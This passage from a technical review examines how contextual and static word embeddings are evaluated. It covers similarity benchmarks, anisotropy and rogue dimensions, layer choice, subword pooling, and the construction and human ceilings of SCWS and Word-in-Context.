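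The rankings also fit poorly with the models' performance elsewhere. GPT-2, an early left-to-right model, scored 0.455 on SimLex-999, barely above word2vec, and did much worse than word2vec on RG-65. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate the 12-layer BERT, beat that model on three of the four benchmarks. Bommasani and colleagues note that several of the models did not reliably beat the static embeddings on these benchmarks, though they did in applications. One possible reason is that using context well improves performance in applications but not on these benchmarks.

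Vulić and colleagues compared vectors for words encoded in isolation with vectors averaged over 10 or 100 sentences, using BERT models for six languages and five tasks. The averaged vectors did better overall, but using 100 sentences instead of 10 brought only a marginal gain. On some tasks, the isolated vectors did almost as well. In matching English words with their Finnish translations, for instance, they scored 0.486, against 0.503 for averages over ten sentences. Including the vectors of BERT's special tokens made the results worse.

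Their layer-by-layer results for English word similarity on Multi-SimLex nearly demonstrate the formal argument in practice. When vectors were averaged over 100 sentences, the first layer scored highest, at 0.513, and the last scored 0.390. The starting vectors, which contain nothing from the surrounding words, scored 0.503, so almost all of the best single-layer score was available before the model used any context. Averaging several lower layers did slightly better than any single layer.

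Ethayarajh's principal-component vectors also score better when taken from lower layers. On SimLex-999, vectors from BERT's second layer scored 0.320 and those from its twelfth scored 0.233. FastText, a static embedding that builds word vectors from word fragments, scored 0.239, and GloVe scored 0.194. FastText beat every BERT layer reported on MEN and WordSim-353, and GPT-2 trailed both static embeddings on all three benchmarks. All these scores are low, and GloVe's is only about half of what Bommasani and colleagues obtained. Ethayarajh left out words that appeared in fewer than five contexts in a fairly small collection of sentences, which may have left many benchmark words without vectors. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models within the experiment than for comparison with other studies.

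BERT's lead also depends on the strength of the static models it is compared with. In one comparison, researchers trained 44 static models, some count-based and others predictive like word2vec, on the same 3.9 billion words, using settings that earlier research had found to work well. The best of them outperformed averaged vectors from the 24-layer BERT on most out-of-context benchmarks, in some cases by as much as 20 points. SimLex-999 was one of the few exceptions, with BERT scoring 0.55.

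This comparison favours static models because it sets the best of 44 on each benchmark against only three versions of BERT, and averages BERT's vectors over at most ten sentences per word. Even so, it shows that beating a standard copy of word2vec or GloVe is weak evidence for contextual models in general. It also casts doubt on any fixed rule about which layers to use, because BERT's 0.55 came from summing its last four layers, whereas lower layers had mostly done better in the earlier experiments.

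### Larger models and lone words

More recent work has repeated these tests with much larger models, often using isolated words again. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, fed about 80,000 single words to seven large models and took the vectors from the final layer, averaging them when a word was split into pieces. Five were open models from 2023 and 2024, including LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Mistral. The other two, from OpenAI and Google, were commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

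One of the tests used analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" The usual method subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman", and looks for the nearest word, which should be "queen". With this method, the OpenAI model got 41% of the questions right, the Google model 40%, GloVe 35%, and word2vec 32%. LLaMA 2 got 14% right, and LLaMA 3 and Mistral about 5% each.

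Mahajan and colleagues conclude that large language models do better on analogies. Their figures support this for the two commercial embedding models, but all five open models did worse than word2vec and GloVe. LLaMA 3 writes fluent English, so its low score probably reflects how its vectors were extracted rather than a poorer representation of English words. The final layer of a left-to-right model serves mainly to predict the next word, and a lone word provides very little context.

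*One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) shows how much the form of the input affects benchmark scores. Ranjan tested seven embedding models on SimLex-999, WordSim-353 and MEN, giving them each word alone, with spaces around it, or after a short prompt. The SimLex-999 scores for four of the models were as follows.

| Model | Word alone | Space on each side | After "meaning:" | After "Represent the semantic concept:" |
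|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3 | −0.07 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| embed-english-v3.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

A researcher who tested voyage-3 only on isolated words would conclude that its vectors don't capture word similarity at all. Adding two blank spaces raises its score by 0.46, although the spaces have no meaning and the model's weights stay the same. The best prompt differs between models, and the longest prompt gives all-mpnet-base-v2 a slightly lower score than no prompt. Ranjan suggests that some of these models were rarely trained on single words, and that a prompt signals that the vector should represent a word's meaning.

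His best result, 0.692, is far above the 0.44 he lists for word2vec and slightly above the average agreement between two human raters on SimLex-999. He used the benchmark itself to choose the best prompt for each model, so the top scores are probably slightly inflated. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and recent models can clearly produce good general-purpose word vectors. But the prompt is the same for every word, so "bank" still has a single vector, and the score doesn't measure how that vector changes in a sentence about a river.

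Layer choice can lower a model's score in the same way. *From Associations to Activations* compares large language models with several baselines, including BERT, and takes the BERT vectors from the final layer. When Vulić and colleagues encoded words without context, averaging the layers up to the sixth gave a mean similarity score of 0.561 across languages, while averaging the top six gave 0.218. BERT might well have been a stronger baseline with vectors from a different layer.

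### When one vector per word is the right tool

For questions about word types, ignoring context is an advantage. "Dog" and "cat" both name animals in any sentence, and people can say so without seeing the words in context. A vector for one occurrence of "dog" also reflects things that have little to do with dogs, such as the word's position in the text. Averaging the vectors from many occurrences reduces these influences.

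Building a bilingual dictionary also requires a vector for each entry, so that a program can match English words with German or Finnish ones. Vulić and colleagues found that averaged BERT vectors could do this, although fastText did better overall. Bommasani and colleagues used averaged vectors to look for associations between professions and gender, race or religion, because most existing measures of such bias require one vector per word. The measures disagreed sharply with one another, but the problem was with the measures rather than the averaging. Static embeddings also take far less computation to use. Apidianaki cites an estimate that running a contextual model typically takes tens of millions of times more, even without counting training.

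In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) asked whether language models and people use words in similar ways across a large set of sentences, even when they complete a particular sentence differently. They used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". At least 100 people had supplied the next word for each one.

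For each word, the researchers averaged its vectors over all the sentences that people had completed with it, and separately over those that a language model had completed with it. Pythia-2.8B computed all the vectors. They compared each word's nearest neighbours in the two sets. For "bee", the five nearest words in the human set were "moth", "mosquito", "spider", "bug" and "bird". In the set based on Pythia-2.8B's own completions, "insect" replaced "bird". Over the 20 nearest neighbours, the average overlap with the human set was 49.8% for Pythia-2.8B's completions and 48.7% for those of a model about a fortieth of its size. Averaging suits this comparison because the question is about each word's overall pattern of use, and both sets of averages come from the same model and readout.

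Ferret offers a way to compare two words without averaging. He takes a sentence containing one word, replaces it with the other, and compares the two words' vectors. In a sentence about "the 1946 disaster", the first contextual layer of ELMo gives "disaster" and "catastrophe" a cosine of 0.89, but "disaster" and "misfortune" only 0.55. The rest of the sentence is the same, so a difference in context cannot explain the gap.

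Ferret tested contextual embeddings on 5,241 nouns in sentences whose words already had WordNet sense labels, so he knew which synonyms fitted each occurrence. For each noun, he ranked up to 40 related words by their similarity to it in the sentence. With BERT's eighth layer, a synonym came first in 36.7% of sentences, compared with 5.3% for random ranking. But ELMo's input layer, which ignores the sentence, reached 30.9%, and its two contextual layers did slightly worse, at 29.3% and 26.9%. Even with real sentences and sense labels, this was not a strong test of context, because many of the synonyms could be found without using the sentence.

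## Measuring how a word's vector changes with context

Averaging a word's vectors hides how they differ from one sentence to the next. A researcher can measure those differences by running a model on many sentences that contain the same word and comparing the vectors. Because this method uses no human ratings, it shows how far the vectors move but not whether they move in the right way. It also relies on cosine similarity, which a few dimensions of each vector can badly distort.

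### How far the vectors move

Ethayarajh used three measures to compare ELMo, 12-layer BERT and GPT-2 on a set of sentences in which many words recur across sentences. For instance, "dog" occurs in one sentence about a panda dog on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back.

The first measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different contexts. For a word w with n occurrences, whose vectors in a given layer are v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, it is

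SelfSim(w) = Σ cos(vⱼ, vₖ) / (n² − n)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different occurrences. If "dog" occurs three times and the cosines between its vectors are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, its self-similarity is 0.6. A static embedding always scores 1.

The second, intra-sentence similarity, shows whether the words in a sentence move towards one another. For a sentence s of n words with mean vector s̄, it is

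IntraSim(s) = Σ cos(s̄, vᵢ) / n

The third, maximum explainable variance, is the largest share of the variation in a word's vectors that lies along a single direction:

MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σσᵢ²

The σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the word's vectors. Each σᵢ² measures the variation along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and σ₁² corresponds to the direction with the most variation.

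Anisotropy affects all three measures. If random words had an average cosine of 0, a self-similarity of 0.95 would suggest that context hardly changes a word's vector. If the average were 0.99, the same score would mean that the word's vectors were less alike across contexts than the vectors of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts a baseline for each layer. For the first two measures, the baseline is the average cosine between randomly chosen words in different contexts. For the third, it is the share of variation in a random collection of word vectors that one direction explains.

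Adjusted self-similarity falls in higher layers of all three models, and it falls furthest in GPT-2. In ELMo, the vectors of words in the same sentence become more alike in higher layers, as if each took on some of the sentence's general topic. In BERT, they mostly become less alike, though they stay more similar than the vectors of random words. In GPT-2, the vectors of two words from the same sentence are about as similar as those of two random words.

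The result for GPT-2's last layer is weaker evidence of context-specificity than it looks. Ethayarajh calls the layer's vectors almost maximally context-specific because their adjusted self-similarity is close to 0. But the adjustment subtracts a baseline, the average cosine between random words, which is close to 1 in that layer. The adjusted score therefore cannot exceed 1 minus the baseline. With a baseline of 0.9, a word with the same vector in every context would score only 0.1. Dividing the adjusted score by 1 minus the baseline would make the maximum 1 whatever the baseline.

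### What the 5% figure means

The adjusted maximum explainable variance averages less than 5% in every layer of all three models. Ethayarajh concludes that even the best static embedding would be a poor replacement for contextualized ones.

That conclusion depends on what counts as variation. The formula does not include a step that subtracts the word's mean vector. If the mean is not subtracted and the vectors have equal length, the share cannot be lower than the word's unadjusted self-similarity, because the mean's direction alone accounts for that much. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, random words have an average cosine of about 0.6, and uses of the same word are generally more alike than that, so the share should be above 60%. Ethayarajh reports about 30% before adjustment, and under 5% for ELMo and BERT. These figures therefore seem to describe variation around the mean, which is the displacements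 discussed in the previous section.

A small share then means that the displacements point in many directions. Suppose a word has 200 occurrences and a mean vector of length 10. Each occurrence's vector lies at distance 1 from the mean, with two on opposite sides along each of 100 axes that are perpendicular to the mean and to one another. No direction explains more than 1% of the variation around the mean, yet any two of the word's vectors have a cosine of at least 0.98, so a static embedding would replace them very well.

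The figure better supports another of Ethayarajh's conclusions, that the models do not simply give each word a few fixed vectors, one for each sense. If "bank" had one vector for money and another for rivers, all its displacements would lie on a single line, and one direction would explain 100% of them. With three fixed vectors, one direction would still explain at least half.

Subtracting the baseline makes the figure harder to interpret, because the difference between two percentages is not a share of the word's variation. For many words, the unadjusted figure is below the baseline, so the adjusted figure is negative.

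### Movement without a change of meaning

Across all layers, the words whose vectors vary most include "the", "of" and "to". In ELMo, the five words with the lowest self-similarity are "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to". Few people would say that "the" changes meaning more than "bank" does. Ethayarajh concludes that the variation comes from the variety of contexts a word appears in rather than its number of meanings.

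Low self-similarity is therefore not evidence of quality, because adding random noise to every vector would also lower it. A more informative test checks whether a word's vectors separate by meaning.

*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes software that measures how a word's vector changes with context, without using human labels. The software collects occurrences of one word from Wikipedia articles in different fields, such as "current" in physics (an electric current), economics (a current account) and geography (an ocean current). Every occurrence starts with the same vector, apart from any information about position, so any separation in later layers must come from context.

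The software measures separation with the silhouette coefficient. For one occurrence, let a be its average distance from the others in its own field and b its average distance from those in the other field. The coefficient is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Marques and colleagues compare two fields at a time because, with three or more, the usual formula uses only the nearest other group. Each score would then depend on which other fields are included.

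An article's field is only a rough substitute for a word's sense. Physics and economics articles differ in vocabulary and style, so even the vectors for "the" might separate by field. Running the software on words with a single meaning would show how much of the separation is due to topic.

### Rogue dimensions

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced most anisotropy to between one and five of a vector's dimensions, or positions in its list of numbers. These "rogue dimensions" have values that are far from zero on average, vary much more than those of other dimensions, or both.

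The vectors u = (10, 1, 0) and v = (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has a length of √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. The entire dot product comes from the first coordinate. Without that coordinate, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

If the first coordinate were 10 for every word, it would push all the cosines towards 1 but largely preserve their order, so a rank correlation would change little. A first coordinate that varies between words distorts their order more. For example, a third vector, w = (2, 1, 0), matches u exactly outside the first coordinate, but its cosine with u is only 0.93, so u appears closer to v than to w.

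| Pair | Original cosine | First coordinate removed | Coordinates standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 0.99 | 0 | −0.58 |
| u and w | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |

The last column comes from subtracting each coordinate's mean over the three vectors and dividing by its standard deviation. The first coordinate now counts no more than the others, and w is closer to u than v is.

Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into the contribution of each dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|), and averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of word pieces from Wikipedia. They then removed the dimension that contributed most and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In the last column below, a value of 1 means that removing the dimension changed nothing important, and a value near 0 means that the original cosines depended almost entirely on it.

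| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from one dimension | Variance explained after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |

In the final layer of XLNet, another language model of about the same size and period, one dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. GPT-2 looks less affected in the last column, but removing three dimensions instead of one reduces its figure to 0.232. Word2vec and GloVe have no dominant dimension, so researchers who had used cosine with static embeddings had little reason to expect the problem.

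These dimensions affect the models' predictions much less than they affect cosine similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted probabilities of words barely changed. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Many of the rogue dimensions respond mainly to full stops or to the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of pieces in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pieces elsewhere. GPT-2 normally adds no marker at the start of a text, so the first piece may be the word a researcher is testing.

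### Corrections and their limits

The simplest correction is standardization. For each dimension i, the researcher computes the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ over a large sample of vectors, and replaces each value xᵢ with

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

A second method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean vector and then removes the few directions along which the vectors vary most, typically seven for vectors of 768 numbers. A third method needs no sample of other vectors. It replaces each number in a vector with its rank, so that a value of 180 counts only as the largest.

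Timkey and van Schijndel tested these methods on SimLex-999 and three other lists of word pairs, using vectors averaged over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardization was the most reliable, improving agreement with human ratings in nearly every layer except BERT's early ones. Ranking helped in every layer, though often by less. Subtracting only the mean did little for the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary greatly.

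After correction, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Upper layers may therefore have scored poorly in earlier studies partly because of cosine rather than a loss of information about meaning. Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, also found that higher layers improved most after correction. Standardization and all-but-the-top worked best together on their word-level tests. Scaling every vector to length 1 changed nothing, because cosine does not depend on length.

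Both teams tested word pairs with averaged vectors, so their gains do not show that corrected cosines follow changes in context any better. More relevant evidence comes from Timkey and van Schijndel, who reran Ethayarajh's analysis with five dimensions removed. The average cosine between random words was then at most 0.25 in every layer, and self-similarity stayed high throughout all the models. In the upper layers, a word's vectors apparently vary much less with context than the original figures suggested.

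Standardization also gives different results depending on the sample. In the earlier example, "bank" had the vector (1, 0) in money sentences and (0, 1) in river sentences, with a cosine of 0. Subtracting the mean of those two vectors leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1. Subtracting a mean over all kinds of words would give another cosine. A score from standardized vectors is hard to reproduce unless the researcher says which texts were used to compute the means and standard deviations.

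### Frequent words look too dissimilar

Frequency was already a problem for static embeddings. Faruqui and colleagues warned that words of similar frequency end up closer together than their meanings justify, and that some words are close to very many others.

With BERT, the effect also appears between uses of the same word. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used about 5,400 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, a dataset that labels whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For each use, they averaged the word's vectors over BERT's last four layers, and they estimated how often the word occurred in BERT's training text. Frequent words had lower cosines between their two uses, both when the meanings matched and when they differed. The effect remained after they controlled for the word's number of senses, its part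 of speech and whether it had the same form in both sentences.

They then counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine was above about 0.8, a threshold they chose using the training data. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, but the cosine rule counted only 25%.

On a second dataset, with graded ratings, a linear model based on cosine explained 44.3% of the variance in human judgments. Adding frequency as a simple correction raised this to only 44.6%.

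Zhou and colleagues suggest that frequent words' vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and found the smallest sphere containing all ten vectors. Its radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Frequent words also tend to have more senses, so the team looked at both factors for the words in Word-in-Context. Frequency alone explained 48% of the variance in radius, and the number of senses alone explained 45%. Together they explained 58%, so the two overlap heavily, but each explains some variance that the other doesn't.

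In two dimensions, the sphere is a circle. If its centre is at distance c from the origin and its radius is r, the directions of the points inside it span an angle of 2 arcsin(r/c). With c = 10, a radius of 2 gives an angle of 23 degrees and a radius of 5 gives 60 degrees. Suppose another word's vector points along the edge of the circle's range of directions, and only vectors within 10 degrees of it count as similar. Then a smaller share of the points in the larger circle count as similar. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this geometry does not explain why frequent words are less similar to themselves across contexts.

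They used uncorrected cosines from layers in which Timkey and van Schijndel had found a dominant rogue dimension, so standardization might reduce the effect. A safer design compares different uses of a single word. The word's overall frequency is then the same for every item, so it cannot affect their ranking, though some senses may still be more common than others.

### Is anisotropy inherent in transformers?

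BERT, GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers, networks built around attention. One possible explanation for their anisotropy is the effect of training on rare word pieces. Training raises the probability of the correct piece and lowers that of all the others, so it repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare pieces in the same direction. On this account, the whole set of vectors then drifts away from the origin.

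*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this with models that read characters or bytes and so have no rare pieces. These models were still anisotropic, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed even more so. Transformers trained on speech were anisotropic in every layer, as were many trained on images. An untrained BERT layer slightly raised the average cosine similarity between the vectors passing through it. During training, attention concentrated on fewer positions, and the vectors used to compute it drifted in shared directions.

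This is strong evidence that rare pieces are not the only cause. The claim that anisotropy is "inherent" is harder to support, because one of the image transformers had almost none and another had little, and the analysis of training covered only one model.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in two families of left-to-right models, the starting vectors of frequent word pieces moved less between later stages of training than those of rare ones. The correlation between frequency and movement was about −0.5. The pattern was weak or absent in EuroBERT, a two-way multilingual family. Low movement during training is compatible with the wide spread that Zhou and colleagues found, because a frequent word can have a stable starting vector and still receive very different vectors in different sentences.

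Bernas and colleagues also argue that anisotropy is not purely a defect. They cite work showing that vectors may not be able to both spread evenly in all directions and form tight clusters, and suggest that concentration in a few directions may help a model generalize. A dominant dimension distorts cosines whatever its cause or its use to the model, so comparing cosines with human ratings doesn't require settling this dispute.

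### Choosing a layer

Recent studies choose different layers for plausible reasons. *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, by Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), takes vectors from the last layer because they have passed through the whole model and should contain the most context. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which matches brain recordings to vectors from Llama 3.1, uses layer 20 of 32 because the final layer presumably has more to do with predicting the next word. It also repeats every comparison with the starting vectors, which is a useful check because they don't depend on context.

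Evidence is growing that word meaning is clearest in a model's middle layers. Marques and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found it clearest in layers 6 to 8 of Llama 2's 32. They also cite a 2026 study of three left-to-right models, ranging from GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. In that study, an ambiguous word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and came back together by the last ones, even though the models' predictions kept diverging. A researcher who looked only at the last layer could conclude that a model had failed to distinguish senses it had separated in earlier layers.

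Word identity also persists through the layers, but unevenly. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier for each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models to recover the original word piece from its vector. This was easy in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. Accuracy rose again in later layers, then fell near the end, so the models do not gradually replace the word with its meaning. Two uses of "bank" can therefore have similar vectors partly because they are the same word, regardless of meaning.

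Rizwan and colleagues found a related error with whole sentences. They compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used mostly the same words but meant something different. The models often placed the sentence with shared words closer than the paraphrase. This error was less common in deeper layers but still occurred. The two embedding models were almost perfect when only a name changed, but did poorly when the change was to a colour, a size or who did what to whom.

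On standard tests of sentence meaning, the best layer was usually among the last few, though often not the very last, and scores on several kinds of task dipped in the middle layers. The middle layers were best for ambiguous words, but that is a different task, and a layer that separates two senses of a word need not give the best summary of a sentence. Reporting every layer is therefore safer than following a fixed rule such as "use the middle layer."

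Combining layers also changes the cosines. In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) tested both the last layer of 24-layer BERT and the sum of its last four layers on short sentences containing ambiguous nouns. For uses with unrelated meanings, the average cosine was 0.44 with the last layer and 0.64 with the sum. For uses with the same meaning, the averages were 0.85 and 0.91. A cosine threshold chosen for one method would therefore not suit the other.

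### Words in several pieces

BERT's tokenizer splits "hitchhiking" into "hitch", "hi" and "king", although "king" is unrelated to the word's meaning. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) compares ways of turning such pieces into one vector. For nouns with one sense, averaging BERT's pieces gave a correlation of 0.38 with similarities computed from WordNet, while using only the longest piece gave 0.31. In XLNet, the longest piece did at least as well as the plain average, so no method is best for every model.

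Vectors for split words were often worse than those for whole words, but they were better for nouns with several senses. Pairs of split words also tended to have higher cosines than pairs of whole words, so a list that mixes the two kinds may give misleading rankings.

In a left-to-right model, only the vector for a word's last piece can include information from the entire word. This is a reason to use that vector, as *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* does. *From Associations to Activations* and Feng and colleagues also use left-to-right models, but they average the vectors for a word's pieces, including those the model computed before reaching the end of the word.

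Pooling makes little difference on some existing tests because they contain few split words. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* reports that BERT's tokenizer splits neither word in 97% of the pairs in CoSimLex and 85% of those in SCWS, an older in-context dataset. Inflection is a more common complication. Zhou and colleagues found higher cosines when a word had the same form in both sentences than when the forms differed, as with "carry" and "carries". Replacing each form with the dictionary form before running the model reduces this effect but makes some sentences ungrammatical.

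### The limit of left-to-right models

A left-to-right model gives a word the same vector whenever the preceding text is the same, as the two "bug" sentences showed. Haber and Poesio ran into this because they put the ambiguous noun near the start of each sentence, as in "The school has prohibited drones" and "The school called Tom's parents." The first sentence is about the school as an institution and the second is about someone who works there, but GPT-2 gives "school" the same vector in both, so Haber and Poesio dropped GPT-2 from their analysis. The identical vectors don't show whether GPT-2 can distinguish the two uses later in the sentence.

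Putting the informative words first solves this problem, but then two uses of a word may have different vectors simply because the model carried over information from the preceding words without combining it with the word itself. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) tests for this by using the model's state at the preceding word to predict the difference between the two vectors. In the deepest layer, the prediction explained only a small part of the difference in all six models, but a quarter of the way through the layers, it explained as much as 44% in some smaller models.

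Another solution is to give the model the sentence twice and use the word's vector from the second copy. By then, the model has already processed the words that come after it. This method doesn't require changing the model's weights, but the repeated sentence is an unusual input.

A more drastic solution is to train the model further so that attention runs in both directions. Feng and colleagues studied two Llama models that other researchers had adapted in this way, by hiding some words and training the model to recover them from the context on both sides. In one test, they used the vector of one word in a five-word sentence to predict a property of another, such as whether the subject was a living thing. The original Llama did poorly when the vector came from a word before the target. Two-way attention made it much better in those cases but worse at using earlier context, especially over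 longer distances.

Contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart, largely restored the lost ability. It also gave the best results on Word-in-Context, where only the smaller Llama, with contrastive training and plain cosine similarity, beat both versions of BERT.

In the smaller Llama, two-way attention alone also raised the average cosine between random words, although the paper's conclusion states the opposite. Contrastive training without labelled pairs lowered the average. Training with labelled pairs raised it further, yet classifiers generally performed best with vectors from those models. A classifier can learn to ignore a dominant direction that affects every cosine comparison.

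These adapted models are useful for producing good word vectors but less suitable for studying the original Llama. The extra training changes the model's weights as well as the direction of its attention, so a better score may reflect abilities the original did not have.

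## Same or different meaning: from SCWS to Word-in-Context

To check whether a word's vectors change correctly with context, researchers need human judgments of words in sentences. The Stanford Contextual Word Similarity set (SCWS) was an early collection of such judgments. Word-in-Context (WiC) later replaced similarity ratings with a yes-or-no question about whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. A model can do fairly well on SCWS while ignoring the sentences. This is much harder on WiC, but WiC's answers depend on how finely a dictionary divides a word's meanings.

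### SCWS: word pairs with sentences attached

*Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes* (Huang, Socher and colleagues, 2012) introduced SCWS because ratings of isolated words don't show which meaning the raters had in mind. "Bat", for example, could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. SCWS contains 2,003 word pairs, with a Wikipedia sentence for each word.

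To build SCWS, researchers sampled words that varied in frequency, number of parts of speech and number of senses in WordNet. For each word they picked a sense at random, then a second word related to that sense, such as a more general term or the name of a part. If the first word had more than five senses, the second could be the same word in a different sense. They then looked for sentences in articles that also contained a word related to the chosen sense. One pair is "bank" in a sentence about the Des Moines River and "money" in a sentence about money laundering. Ten people on Mechanical Turk rated the similarity of each pair.

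The team's own model sorted each word's contexts into K = 10 groups and learned a vector for each group. It compared word w in sentence c with word w′ in sentence c′ as follows:

sim = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(c, w, i) p(c′, w′, j) d(μᵢ(w), μⱼ(w′))

Here μᵢ(w) is the vector for the word's i-th group, p(c, w, i) is the likelihood that this use of the word belongs to that group, and d is a similarity measure. With one vector per word, the model's Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.586. Ten equally weighted vectors per word raised it to 0.628. Using the sentences to set the weights raised it to 0.657, a further gain of only 0.029. The same step added 0.001 in a count-based model tested for comparison.

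In *WiC*, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) later scored ordinary word2vec vectors on SCWS. Word2vec ignores the sentences, yet it reached 0.65, almost the same as the best model from 2012. This is possible because 88% of the pairs are two different words, and much of the variation in the ratings comes from the words themselves. "Bank" and "money" will usually seem more alike than two unrelated words, whatever sentences they appear in.

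The other 241 pairs contain the same word twice, so context should matter most there. A static embedding gives all of them the maximum cosine of 1. People rated them 6.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.6 for the whole set, so even these pairs do little to penalize a model that ignores context. SCWS also gives each word in a pair only one sentence, so it can't show whether the rating would change in a different sentence.

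### Did word2vec beat the human ceiling?

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados also found that the average correlation was 0.35 between two raters and 0.52 between one rater and the average of the others. They treated 0.52 as an upper bound on human performance and noted that word2vec easily exceeds it. Word2vec's score shows that SCWS barely tests the use of context, but it doesn't show that the model is better than people, because an average of ten ratings is much less noisy than a single rater's.

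A standard calculation estimates how well a model could do. Suppose each rating is the sum of a true score, which is the same for all raters, and a random error. If the errors are independent and equally large on average, the correlation between two raters equals the share of the variance that comes from true scores, here r = 0.35. Averaging k ratings leaves the true scores unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is then given by the Spearman-Brown formula:

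R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (10 × 0.35) / (1 + 9 × 0.35) = 3.5 / 4.15 ≈ 0.84

A model that predicted the true scores perfectly would correlate with the average ratings at √0.84, or about 0.92, well above word2vec's 0.65.

Under the same assumptions, one rater's correlation with the true scores should be √0.35, or 0.59. The average of nine raters has a reliability of 0.83, so its correlation with the true scores should be 0.91. Multiplying the two gives an expected correlation of 0.54 between one rater and the average of the other nine, close to the 0.52 that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados measured. A correlation of about 0.52 is therefore normal for a single noisy rater, even when the averages are fairly reliable.

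The estimate of 0.92 is approximate. The formula was derived for Pearson's coefficient, while the agreement figures use Spearman's. It also assumes that all raters are equally careful, which is unlikely for paid online workers. These problems probably don't change the conclusion, since even a pairwise agreement of 0.25 would give a ceiling of 0.88.

Independence is a more serious assumption. If most raters skimmed the sentences and judged the words alone, the formula would count this shared habit as part of the true score. The high ratings for same-word pairs suggest such a habit, because the team had chosen two different WordNet senses for each pair. But some of those senses may have been close in meaning, which could also explain the ratings. In either case, high reliability shows that a new group of similar raters would give similar averages, but it doesn't show that the averages reflect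 the sentences.

### One word, two sentences

WiC removes the differences between words by using the same word in both sentences. A model has to decide whether the word has the same meaning in each. In one item, "bed" appears in a sentence about rubbish on a river bed and another about keeping a glass of water beside a bed, so the correct answer is "different". In another item, "window" refers to a period of time in both sentences, so the correct answer is "same".

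The sentences are usage examples from WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet, a database of English verbs. A pair is labeled "same" if both examples illustrate the same dictionary sense, and "different" otherwise. The dataset has 5,428 items for training, 638 for development and 1,400 for testing, with equal numbers of the two labels. The target words are all nouns or verbs. No test sentence appears in the training data, and only 36% of the target words in the test set do.

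WordNet makes many distinctions that ordinary speakers hardly notice. It lists more than 40 senses of the verb "run", including separate ones for moving fast and travelling rapidly. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore removed pairs whose senses were directly linked in WordNet, shared a parent, or shared one of its 44 broad categories, such as "shape" or "substance".

Four people then labelled 100 test items each, without a dictionary, and matched the official labels 80% of the time on average. On a sample of the removed items, two people matched them only 57% of the time on average. The rule targeted pairs of different senses, so nearly all the removed items were presumably labelled "different". If so, people judged the meanings to be the same in about 43% of the sampled items, where WordNet separates them.

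The 80% is not a strict ceiling either. It measures how often one person, without seeing the list of senses, agrees with a dictionary. The majority vote of several people might agree more often, and a model trained on thousands of labelled items can learn where the dictionary tends to divide meanings.

### The context-free baseline

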